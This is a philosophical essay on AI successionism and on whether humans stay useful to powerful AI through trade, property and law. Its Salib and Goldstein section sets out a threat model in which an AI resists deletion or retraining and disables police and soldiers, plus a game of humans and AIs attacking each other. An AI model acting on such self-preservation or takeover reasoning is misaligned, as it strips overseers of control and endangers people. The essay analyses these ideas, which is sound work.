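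Probably only a minority of AI researchers think AI should replace humanity. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has questioned people in Silicon Valley off the record, writes that a few people there hope machines will run the world. But some people with similar views are powerful. Scott Alexander's blog essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) quotes press reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers thought Musk was endorsing human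 replacement, although he didn't say what should happen to humans afterwards.

Torres objects that the term "AI successionism" hides how many people want to replace humanity. Many people in Silicon Valley reject AI as humanity's successor but still want "posthumans" to replace the biological species. They hope to become posthumans themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. If that worked, people alive today might survive in some form even if no human beings did.

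In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander doubts that people will merge with AI by default. Surgeons could already implant guns in people's arms, but nobody wants this. A useful merger with AI would mean rewiring most of the brain, which might leave it unclear whether the brain was still the same person's. A merged mind also might not be able to compete with a pure AI. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. If merged minds follow the same pattern, merging will help people keep up with AI for only a short time.

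*The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains the view's appeal psychologically. Thinking about the risks of AI is painful, especially for people who build it, so they may welcome an ideology that presents replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This might explain why successionism spreads, but it doesn't show whether the arguments for it are sound.

### The argument from human wickedness

The philosopher Eric Dietrich thinks that humans should leave because they behave badly. In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), he compares humanity to an asteroid, citing the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species will be extinct in 100 years if people go on destroying the biosphere at the 2002 rate. People also abuse, rape and murder one another, and Dietrich argues that evolution explains much of this. When a new male takes over a troop of langur monkeys, he kills the infants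 his predecessor fathered. Dietrich sees the same inheritance in humans, citing the finding that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed. He concludes that education won't cure such behaviour unless a society imposes that education by draconian means.

Dietrich would regret the loss of art and science if humans died out without successors. He therefore proposes that engineers build "Homo sapiens 2.0", a race of machines with the good parts of human nature but without the urges behind the worst crimes. He argues that humans should die out once those machines exist. His proposal assumes that the mind is a kind of computation, and that researchers will therefore eventually find its algorithms and be able to remove the harmful parts.

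Dietrich also answers the objection that machines raised on pure science, never having believed that thunder was a god's hammer, might feel no awe at anything. They might then lack the motive to make art or do science, and become good but dull caretakers of the planet. He replies that some problems would astonish even a thorough materialist. He expects the machines to feel wonder when they find that they are conscious but can't explain why, and that philosophers have worked on the same problems since Plato without solving them.

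Dietrich's argument is weakest where he concludes that, because a tendency evolved, people cannot change it. All humans share the same evolutionary history, yet murder is many times more common in some countries than in others, so laws, policing and customs evidently make a large difference. His concern for other species is also a reason for people to use less land, and it supports replacing humanity only if machines would use even less. A growing machine population would need energy and metals, and freedom from jealousy or racism would not by itself stop it from clearing rainforests to get them.

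### Shiller's argument from better lives

A more careful argument appeals to well-being. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues in roughly these steps:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and impossible desires.
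3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Resources are finite, and artificial creatures could have better lives than humans while using fewer of them.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, so the cost to people now alive would be low.

He uses these claims to derive the Artificial Replacement Thesis, which holds that once such creatures are possible, people should engineer humanity's extinction and devote its resources to them.

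Shiller rules out forcing extinction on people who don't want it, and nobody would have to commit suicide. Instead, each generation could be much smaller than the one before, or people could raise artificial children in place of biological ones. He leaves open whether anyone has a duty to help replace humanity. A right to reproductive autonomy might permit people to keep having biological children, but he thinks replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing".

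Most of Shiller's philosophical argument concerns the claim about future generations. It starts from the more familiar belief that people shouldn't ruin the future for a small benefit to themselves. This belief raises a well-known puzzle. Suppose a country can either conserve its resources or use them up. If it conserves them, the people born in the next century will have lives worth 80 on some scale of well-being. If it uses them up, the people born will have lives worth 50, which is still worth living. But the policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so different people would be born under each policy. Nobody who gets 50 could have had 80, because they wouldn't have existed under the other policy.

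Most people still think that using up the resources would be wrong. If doing so would harm no particular person, it may be wrong simply because 50 is less than 80. Shiller argues that the same reason supports choosing 95 over 80, even if the people with 95 are artificial. He considers the reply that doing harm is worse than failing to help, but finds that distinction doubtful in general and hard to apply when different people would exist in each case. Most policies also have both good and bad effects on the distant future, so if only the bad effects counted, hardly any policy would be permissible.

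But we can explain why ruining the future is wrong without accepting this symmetry. Perhaps everyone who will ever live, whoever they turn out to be, has a claim to a decent minimum, such as clean air and enough food. A country that takes this away violates the claims of people who will exist. If it declines to create happier beings, those beings never exist and have no claims. On this account, people must not leave their descendants in squalor, but they don't have to replace them with happier beings. This differs from the view that we owe little to future generations, which Shiller regards as extreme, because we may still owe future people a great deal.

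Shiller also draws on Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child likely to have the best life out of those they could have. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, he says, the principle seems to favour the artificial child, and it should not matter that she is made of silicon. Savulescu wrote about medical choices in ordinary reproduction. Parents who choose between embryos will raise a human child of their own either way, so they give up little by following his principle. People asked to have no biological children may be giving up something central to their lives. Shiller's claim that the sacrifice is comparatively small therefore depends on how far they would come to love artificial children as their own.

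### Imperfection, enhancement and variety

One of three objections Shiller answers is that struggle and limitation make human lives better. He grants that overcoming obstacles can be valuable, but finds it very unlikely that evolution gave people exactly the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that they will value solvency more later. If some imperfections do make life better, designers could build them into artificial creatures. They could even design creatures whose neuroses usually keep them from finding romantic love.

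Another objection is that people could use medicine and genetic engineering to improve themselves. Shiller expects this to be harder than building new minds, because the body was not designed for easy repair, and genes interact with one another and with the environment in complicated ways. Even perfected humans would need food and space. His reply requires only that enhancement be more expensive than building artificial minds.

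The remaining objection to replacing humanity is that humans add to the variety of the world, as pandas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans, who have similar bodies and goals. He adds that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to increase variety. But he allows that a token number of humans could live on in small communities, since preserving a species doesn't require a large population.

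Shiller treats this concession briefly, but it matters more than that suggests because it allows a division like Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, in which humans keep a tiny share of resources. Scarcity is then a reason to limit humanity's share, but hardly a reason to end humanity. A commenter on *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* takes a similar attitude to an imagined forest better than any on Earth. The commenter would be elated to see it grow somewhere and would happily let it replace many poorer forests, but would not want it to replace them all.

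In a footnote, Shiller extends the argument to other animals. He says it is about as plausible that people should end all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer a great deal and artificial creatures could use the same resources better. Some readers will take this as evidence that a premise is false. Shiller invites that response in his conclusion, saying the argument can be read as a reductio, a proof that its assumptions lead to an absurd conclusion. These readers still have to say which assumption they reject. He thinks the candidates are that people can create and recognise artificial minds, that nothing about humans is irreplaceable, and that we owe a good deal to future generations.

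### Killing, dying out and living side by side

"Replacement" can describe very different events. An AI might kill everyone, people might stop having children while AI systems take over their work and homes, or successors might spread through the galaxy while humans continue to live on Earth.

Almost everyone who defends human extinction condemns killing people to bring it about. The philosopher David Benatar, who argues that it is wrong to have children, accepts extinction by dying out but not by killing. The ordinary reasons against killing apply, since killing eight billion people would wrong each of them, no matter how happy the minds that replaced them were.

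Humanity could die out within one lifetime or over many. If nobody had another child, the last human would die about 120 years from now. If every woman had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and a population of eight billion would shrink to about eight million in ten generations and to a single person in about 33, or roughly a thousand years. Nobody would need to die early in either case, but it would matter a great deal why people had so few children. They might have lost interest in children, or wanted them but been unable to afford them because AI had bid up the price of land. A persuasive AI might also have used bad arguments to talk them out of having children. A decline can look voluntary in the birth statistics even if many people would have chosen otherwise.

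Alexander describes a hopeful future in which AIs and cyborgs colonise the galaxy. They remember their human forebears fondly and make art that people can't follow, just as a caveman couldn't follow *Ulysses*. Humans mostly stay behind, and may survive on Earth or die out because they prefer sexbots to real relationships. Almost everything successionists hope for happens whether or not humans survive. A successionist who insists that humans die out needs a further reason, such as the human wickedness Dietrich describes or the extra resources Shiller wants to free.

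Alexander objects to replacing humanity by force. He imagines a fleet of aliens, more advanced than humans, coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. He expects that even Page would want humans to win, because people's rights to life, liberty and property still hold against superior beings. The example is good evidence against violent replacement, but it doesn't apply to a gradual decline in births, which would not take anyone's life or property.

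### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres, who has written at length on the ethics of human extinction, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, a difference similar to that between dying and being dead. Going extinct might involve terror, pain and early death. The state of being extinct begins when no humans are left, so nobody is there to suffer from it.

Philosophers disagree about what makes human extinction bad. On what Torres calls equivalence views, which Torres broadly shares, extinction is bad only if the process of going extinct is bad, so nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered. On further-loss views, the state of being extinct is also bad, because of everything that would never exist. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity kept its population steady for another ten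 million years. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who did most to popularise the further-loss view, held that the difference between losing 99 per cent of humanity and losing all of it is far greater than the difference between losing 99 per cent and losing nobody.

Pro-extinctionists hold that it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to survive. Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. On this reasoning, an empty world has an advantage over a populated one and no disadvantage. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has examined an argument that some suffering is so deep that no amount of happiness elsewhere could make up for it. If that is right, and some people in every generation suffer that deeply, even billions more happy lives would not make up for their suffering.

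These arguments support ending humanity, but they don't clearly support creating successors. If the problem is suffering, leaving Earth empty would solve it, but replacing humans with AIs wouldn't if the AIs suffered too. A follower of Benatar has no reason to create even happy AIs, since nobody would be deprived of happiness if they were never created. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* likewise distinguishes pessimists and radical environmentalists, who want no more creatures like us, from people in the technology industry who want a new species to take over.

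| | AI kills everyone | People freely stop having children and leave no successors | People freely stop having children and leave conscious, happy successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad | Not bad |
| Further-loss views | Terrible, and made worse by any lasting loss | Bad | Depends on whether the successors carry on what would otherwise be lost |
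| Pro-extinctionist views | Usually a terrible way to reach a better state | Better than survival | Depends on whether the successors cause suffering or damage |

People most troubled by an empty world are often the easiest to persuade that humans are replaceable. Someone who regrets extinction because it would prevent trillions of happy lives has no basic objection if those lives belong to AIs, and may prefer it if AIs would be happier. Someone with an equivalence view may not mind a gradual decline but sees no duty to bring it about, because nobody suffers if the happier beings never exist.

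Further-loss views differ in what they count as a loss. If the loss is one of total well-being, successors could make up for it many times over. If it is the loss of human friendship, dance and jokes, AI would have to continue those particular things, and a civilisation that only did better mathematics would not replace them.

People who say they want to prevent human extinction may also disagree about what counts as human, and so want incompatible futures. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, for example, use "human" to include any descendants with moral status at least comparable to ours, even if they aren't biological. By that definition, AI could wipe out every member of our species without causing "human extinction", if it counted as such a descendant.

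### Whether the successors would be conscious

The successionist argument depends most heavily on the assumption that successors could benefit. If they feel nothing, and only beings with feelings have well-being, then replacing humans with them would give resources to beings with no well-being rather than to happier ones, and would cause all the losses that further-loss views describe.

Shiller argues briefly that artificial minds could be conscious. Neurons appear to control everything people do, and artificial devices already copy some of what neurons do. Combining enough of these devices in the right structure should produce something that acts as people do. People infer that other animals have experiences because the animals' behaviour, and the processes that cause it, are similar to their own, and they could reason the same way about machines. Shiller admits that a creature might act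 as people do without feeling what they feel.

His argument is strongest for a machine that closely copies the brain. An AI could become more capable than people without working like a brain, in which case similar behaviour would be weaker evidence of similar experience. Alexander points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that current AI systems have nothing like them. He leaves open whether all sufficiently capable information processing is conscious or only a small subset of it. If only a small subset is, competition could favour AIs that are highly capable but feel nothing.

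Alexander illustrates the risk with an AI that turns the galaxy into paperclips. It isn't conscious and makes no art. It studies physics only to help it make paperclips, and it erases the records of human history because they contain useful atoms. He also asks whether successors would be distinct individuals or more like a hive mind, and whether they would care for music, which may be an accident of how human brains work. Philosophy and music might not survive, but any capable AI would keep some curiosity, since nearly every goal requires knowledge of the world.

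Uncertainty about consciousness does not by itself defeat the case for replacement. Suppose the human future is worth 1 unit, and a future of conscious successors would be worth 100. Unconscious successors would be worth nothing. If p is the probability that the successors are conscious, then

expected value of replacement = 100 × p.

A 5 per cent chance of a future worth 100 units has an expected value of 5 units, five times the value of the human future. Anyone who simply maximises expected value would therefore take the gamble, despite the 95 per cent chance that nothing of value would remain.

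But humans and successors could also share resources. Suppose humans keep 1 per cent, successors get the rest, and value rises in proportion to resources. The successors' share has an expected value of 4.95 units and the human share is worth 0.01, for a total of 4.96. Keeping humans alive therefore lowers the expected value by less than 1 per cent, and it guarantees that some conscious life continues. It also leaves people who might discover a mistake. Even a convinced successionist has a strong reason to accept that loss unless she is almost certain that the successors would be conscious.

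Waiting could also sacrifice little. If the future might last ten million years, postponing a decision for a thousand years would use up 0.01 per cent of it, and researchers could spend that time studying consciousness. But waiting helps only if people can eventually answer the question. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to think that we could never know whether we had created artificial minds. If so, replacing humanity would be just as much of a gamble after a thousand years of research, and living alongside AI would be safer.

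These calculations assume that the worst result is worth nothing, but it could be worse than that, because conscious successors might suffer. The possibility that AIs are conscious is also a reason not to treat them as mere equipment, even for people who doubt that AI should inherit the world. Shulman and Bostrom noted that some philosophers think a being could have moral status without consciousness, in which case a world of non-conscious AIs might not be worthless.

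Alexander thinks that the kind of successor he would accept won't appear by default, and that building it takes the same work as building an AI that people could trust with decisions about humanity's fate. If people skipped that work because they believed AI deserves to inherit the world anyway, nobody would know whether the successor was a civilisation or a machine that only made paperclips.

### Keeping humanity without ranking it first

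So far the dispute has been about which beings would have better lives. Several philosophers deny that humanity's claim to continue depends on the answer.

In his essay "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who come to Earth. They know human history well and conclude that things here will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who thinks ethics requires complete impartiality might feel obliged to help the aliens. Williams thinks the right question to ask such a person is which side he is on.

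Williams denies that the universe has a point of view from which anything could matter more or less, so he isn't claiming that humans matter most to it. Things matter to people, who judge them from within human life, and any argument about the aliens has to be made from there. A human who concludes that humanity should go has used human values to do so, and Williams sees no higher authority that could require anyone to apply those values against everyone they know.

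But loyalty has limits. A citizen may hope that her own country loses an unjust war and still know which side she is on. If humans kept billions of conscious beings in torment and could never stop, the aliens would have a good case for at least restraining them. Williams's question works much better against the claim that humans should leave merely because somebody else would be happier here, since a family doesn't have to give up its house just because another family would enjoy it more.

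The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave another reason to decline a better replacement. He held that people have reason to preserve particular valuable things that already exist, and not only to maximize value. Suppose a town has a good bronze statue, and a sculptor offers to melt it down and cast a slightly better one. If only the amount of value mattered, the town should accept. Many people would refuse, even if they admitted that the new statue would be better, because they value this particular statue and not merely the amount of value it contains.

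Cohen's view gives us reason to preserve anything valuable that already exists, including humanity and any conscious AI that gets built, so it doesn't depend on naturalness, which Shiller dismisses as an arbitrary thing to prize. But Cohen thought a large enough gain could justify destroying something valuable, and successionists promise an enormous gain. His view therefore protects humanity most when successors could achieve nearly the same gain while humanity survives.

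It is also unclear what preserving humanity would mean, since humanity continues only because new people replace those who die. Moravec and Sutton could say that AI is simply the next generation. Whether that is right depends on how much AI would inherit from humans. Children learn their parents' language, take over their quarrels and jokes, and gradually change them. An AI that grew up among people might do something similar, but one that erased the record of human history would not be our descendant.

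The philosopher Johann Frick asks why humanity should survive at all. One answer is that more happy lives are better, but this would favor replacing humans if AIs can be happier. Frick explores a different answer, that humanity is valuable for its own sake and the fitting response to that value is to sustain it. People who love a language want someone to go on speaking it, but they don't necessarily want as many speakers as possible. Similarly, a person can want humanity to continue without thinking that each extra person makes the world better.

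If Frick's second answer is right, humans have a reason, which their moral status alone could not supply, to have enough children to keep humanity going. The answer doesn't specify how many people that takes. A few million might be enough, so it is compatible with Shiller's small communities and with successors who own nearly everything else. It supports humanity's continued existence, but not humans keeping their work or authority.

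Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça make the stronger claim that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should therefore protect them from extinction. If that value is absolute, no amount of machine happiness could outweigh it. But successionists expect AI to be sentient, conscious and rational too. If those properties give humanity absolute value, AIs that have them would presumably also have absolute value, and the claim would then forbid sacrificing either group for the other.

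### What the last generations would lose

Samuel Scheffler's work bears on whether extinction could be as comfortable as Shiller supposes. Scheffler asks people to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. He expects them to be deeply distressed even though their own lives are no shorter, and to find that much of what they do has lost its point. A researcher looking for a cancer treatment that will take fifty years to develop might see no reason to continue the work. Scheffler expects much the same despair in a second case, where everyone becomes infertile and humanity ends without anyone dying early.

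He concludes that people depend on the existence of later generations more than they realise, partly because some projects take longer than a lifetime and partly because a person who values a song, a friendship or a tradition usually wants it to last. If he is right, even a gentle extinction might make the lives of the last few generations much worse, and Shiller's principle requires sacrifices only if they are comparatively small.

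Shiller says that the last humans would not have to feel lonely or desperate, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, goes further, arguing that creating such beings could make human lives more meaningful, partly because they could provide a "collective afterlife", a continuation of human-like lives after we die. This may answer part of Scheffler's worry, since a mathematician could hope that AIs would finish her proof. But someone developing a cancer treatment for humans could not hope that AIs would need it, and a priest or a folk singer might doubt that AIs would care about their work.

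How well successors could console the last humans therefore depends on how human-like the successors are. This is in some tension with the promise that they will be far better than us, because minds that live for thousands of years without illness or jealousy might have little use for most of what people hope to pass on.

### The charge of prejudice

When Page called Musk a "specieist", he was comparing a preference for humans with racism. Shiller argues more mildly that people are attached to their own kind, and that similar attachments have produced well-known biases in favour of one's own sex, race or subculture. He asks readers to set such biases aside when they judge his argument.

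Alexander replies with the case of Native Americans who didn't want English colonists to wipe them out. It would be strange to call that preference racist, because wanting your own people to survive is different from thinking that other people matter less. The Native Americans didn't have to believe they were superior to the English, and could have admitted that the English had better ships.

Williams adds that racists have seldom offered skin colour as a sufficient reason for anything. They have usually claimed that it went with stupidity or vice, and those claims were false. People who rush to help a stranger because she is human don't rely on any such false claim. They treat her humanity as a reason in itself, and most of us understand them. A successionist can answer that being open about a bias doesn't make it fair. An employer who openly hires only members of his own tribe treats other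 applicants unjustly, even if he never calls them stupid.

The charge fits the employer because he wrongs applicants who exist and have a claim to fair treatment. If conscious AIs existed and people tortured them, or denied them any protection because they were made of silicon, the comparison with racism would be apt. But people who decline to create their own replacements don't treat anyone unfairly, since the replacements never exist. People who keep a share of the world for their children while leaving room for others don't treat anyone unfairly either.

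Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls his own view "human chauvinism". In a lecture at Harvard, he argued that humanity should stay in control of events because it built society and civilisation, even if AI joins the conversation. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees that humans should keep their primacy, but criticises him for defending it without appealing to virtue or value. History is an uncertain basis for a permanent claim, because AI may eventually have built more of civilisation than humans did. It does, however, give people a reason to care about the world their ancestors made.

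An AI might not share that reason. Williams's question appeals to people who already side with humanity, but a mind with no attachment to humanity could answer that it is on its own side.

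## The claim that humans stay because they are useful

An AI that cared nothing for people might still have reasons to deal with them. A baker can sell bread to customers she dislikes, and she refrains from robbing the shop next door partly because she depends on the law that protects her own. If an AI were in a similar position, humans could keep a role without persuading it that they matter morally. They would sell it things it wants and live under laws it has its own reasons to obey.

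This would be a great advantage, because nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably want what people want. Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from this problem in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They point out that buyers and sellers usually want different things too, and that contracts let them cooperate anyway.

### Trading with an AI that is better at everything

An AI could gain by hiring someone who is worse than it at every task. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or make 20 care visits, while a human can write 1 report or make 1 visit. The AI gives up 5 reports for each visit it makes, while the human gives up only 1. Because the human gives up less to make a visit, they have a comparative advantage in visits, and both sides gain if the AI trades the human between 1 and 5 reports for each visit.

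Say the AI needs 20 visits and the price is 3 reports per visit. If the AI makes the visits itself, it spends an hour on them and writes no reports. If it hires 20 people for an hour each, it can spend its own hour writing 100 reports, pay them 60, and keep 40. The 20 people receive 60 reports between them, when they could have written only 20 themselves.

A better AI doesn't necessarily end this trade. If it could write 1,000 reports an hour but still make only 20 visits, it would give up 50 reports for each visit, so it could offer people up to ten times as many reports per visit as before. If it could make 200 visits an hour but still write only 100 reports, it would give up half a report for each visit, and people would do better to write reports and trade them for visits. The gain disappears only if the AI's ratio equals the human's, for instance at 100 reports or 100 visits an hour.

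In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) uses this reasoning to forecast lasting, well-paid human work. The example depends on the AI's hour being scarce. An AI can copy itself, but each copy needs computing power, or compute, which is limited at any time. Compute spent on care visits is unavailable for engineering, so people, whose brains use no compute, might make the visits while AI does the engineering. Smith also expects AI to make society very rich. He thinks that if output per person reached $10 million a year, rich customers would happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

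Smith assumes that people own the AI and collect its profits. Salib and Goldstein extend the argument to an AI with goals of its own. Their example is an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers, of which there are infinitely many. If it used compute to steer robots around its server racks, it would find fewer primes. It might therefore offer people something in return for looking after the racks, perhaps the formula for a vaccine.

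### When a person costs more than the work is worth

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living. In the example, no one can earn more than the value of 5 reports an hour, which might not cover an hour's share of food and rent. *On comparative advantage and AGI* raises this objection by pointing to the decline of horses, which people now keep largely for entertainment. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few remaining tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages.

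Smith answers that as society gets richer, people will pay more for whatever AI does best, which makes it more expensive to use AI for anything else. This is a good reason to expect some demand for human work while compute is scarce, but it doesn't show that wages will stay above any particular level.

Smith concedes a more serious limit. People don't need compute, but they do need energy and land, as data centres do. Suppose the energy and land that keep one person alive for an hour could instead run the AI for six minutes. The AI needs three minutes to make a care visit, and could write 5 reports in that time. The resources are worth 10 reports to the AI, while the person's hour of work is worth at most 5. If the AI controls the resources, it gains by dropping the person, even though the person still has a comparative advantage in visits.

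This could happen without violence if AI's owners outbid other people for energy. Smith notes that horses lost their place largely because the land under their stables and the time people spent caring for them became more valuable for other purposes. He also cites a famine in late nineteenth-century India that killed millions, which historians think was made worse by growing cash crops.

His first reason for hope is that chips are very hard to make. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be limiting the supply of compute. Salib and Goldstein similarly suggest that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors and then be short of compute but not energy. But such an AI might also find cheaper ways to make chips, which could make energy or land scarce again.

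Smith also hopes that governments will tax AI's owners or limit the resources AI uses. When he republished the essay in 2026, he said that readers could take it as an argument for some restriction on data centres. That seems sensible, but it changes the argument, because people who survive thanks to a government reserving energy for them don't survive on the value of their work alone.

### Living on property

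The AI in the last example could drop the person because it controlled the energy and land. If she owned them, it would have to buy them from her, and she could live on the proceeds without working.

Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer law to values*, defends this kind of reliance on property and law. He asks readers to imagine choosing a new country. Most would want a place where their skills were in demand, goods were cheap and they had little reason to fear robbery. Few would look for a country whose inhabitants were weak and stupid, or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Someone choosing a country to retire to would care less about the market for her skills, but just as much about robbery.

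Hanson applies this to robots, by which he means AI in general. As long as robots are not much more capable than people, he argues, people should want them to be productive, law-abiding partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be like retirees with few skills to offer, and will mainly need the robots to respect their property. He thinks humans could have a long and prosperous future if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves. He expects that world to be rich enough for humans' "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable place in it, though not a central one.

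Hanson doesn't think the robots' values would matter much. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose ideal is AI that we can prove will always have benign values and pass them on to any AI it creates. Hanson thinks it would be far easier for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties.

The retirees would keep a role as owners even if they had no work and no votes. Property can be fairly secure without votes. Salib and Goldstein observe that US courts enforce the contracts of immigrants and foreign companies, who can't vote in federal elections. Few governments tax these groups into ruin, because doing so would sacrifice the benefits of trade.

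But Hanson's retirees would need assets to live on. A woman who owned nothing and lived on her wages would need to acquire a share of land, companies or public funds before her work lost its value. Her income would also have to keep up with the price of food and housing, which could rise quickly if AIs competed for the same land. Even then, she would be secure only as long as AIs that could take her property had a reason not to.

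### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, try to answer that question with game theory. They consider AIs that have their own goals, can plan strategically, and are strong enough that humans can't reliably control them. Current law treats an AI as its maker's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it has a strong incentive to delete or retrain the old one. The old AI couldn't then pursue its goals, so it has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disable anyone who might help the company, which would probably include police and soldiers.

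Salib and Goldstein treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another. Each can attack, aiming to disable the other side for good, or can leave it alone. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side is peaceful, an attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, a side that fights back gets 1,000 and a side that does nothing gets 0. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if both stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

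Humans and AIs can't escape this conflict by signing a peace treaty, because if one side broke the treaty and won, no court would be left to punish it. Threatening AIs with legal penalties wouldn't help either, since they already expect humans to shut them down.

Humans could promise not to delete AIs but still make them work. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys under this arrangement gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers that to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But this peace is fragile. The AIs must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so if a one-sided attack yielded only 3,999 in total, no split would satisfy both. Any concession to the AIs also comes out of the humans' share, so the AIs would have reason to expect humans to withdraw it later.

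Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have. The most important is the right to make contracts, such as an agreement to design a vaccine in return for computer time. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets a payoff of 5 and leaves the seller with 0. Both sides expect to be cheated, so they don't trade, and each gets 1. If a court will enforce the deal, cheating brings 2 and honest trade brings 3, so both sides keep their word. AIs also need property rights, or anyone could take what they earned. They need the right to sue people who damage them, or a human could force an AI to accept terms by threatening to destroy it.

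A single trade earns each side 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking, and the total keeps growing as long as they trade.

This sum treats a distant gain as worth just as much as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would in general only increase the number of trades required. That holds only if the players are patient enough. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, then even an endless series is worth

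3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *d*).

If *d* is 0.999, the whole series is worth 3,000, and attacking yields more however long the trade might have lasted. Trading is the better choice only if its value falls by less than 0.06 per cent with each trade. That could easily be true for players who make thousands of trades a day, but it might not be for players who expect their partner to become useless soon.

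Mutual attack is also a stable outcome. An AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. Peace therefore requires each side to trust the other to choose trade. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs legal rights would help here too, because it would show that humans intend to cooperate.

They support the argument with evidence about people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and conflict found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. This is moderately good evidence that trade makes violence less attractive. But neither side in these cases was nearly as far ahead of the other as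 a superhuman AI might be of humans.

### AIs that need nothing from humans

Salib and Goldstein exclude the most powerful AIs from their argument. If an AI could defeat humanity at almost no cost and had nothing to gain from trade, they think giving it rights would make no difference to how it treated people: "We are dead either way." They don't assume every superintelligence would be like this, since one might still be short of compute or be deterred by what people could destroy before losing.

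The cost of fighting can protect a weaker side. Suppose a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40 per cent from war, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more. If AIs were instead 95 per cent likely to win, they could expect 76 per cent from war and humans 4 per cent, so humans could hope to negotiate a share of between 4 and 24 per cent. If AIs were certain to win and the war destroyed nothing, humans would have nothing to bargain with.

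An AI with no use for human work might still buy land or computers from humans, but only until it had bought everything it wanted. Salib and Goldstein therefore say that the peace can last only while human work remains valuable. How long that is depends on how quickly AI stops relying on people, which they would try to slow down by law. AIs would have no right to improve or copy themselves without oversight, and heavy penalties would deter them from buying weapons or political influence.

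### Why robbing humans might alarm every AI

Guive Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) doesn't require humans to do anything useful. Assadi argues that AIs with property would have a reason to protect everyone's. If a group of AIs robbed humans, every AI would have to wonder whether it might be next. Even AIs that kept their property would be worse off, because others would stop working and investing for fear of losing theirs.

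Assadi compares this to Alaska, whose total wealth he puts at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take that wealth, and could easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody in any state would trust property rights afterwards. On this view, humans could be as idle as Hanson's retirees and still be safe.

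He also cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, where the Bolsheviks seized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and banned private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated from the policy. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so we can't blame the whole collapse on the seizures.

An example from Salib and Goldstein fits Assadi's argument better. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their assets. Foreign merchants who had lent them money couldn't get it back, and became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. The fear spread as Assadi would predict, and the whole country became poorer. But the Inquisition kept confiscating assets, because it kept the money and others bore most of the cost.

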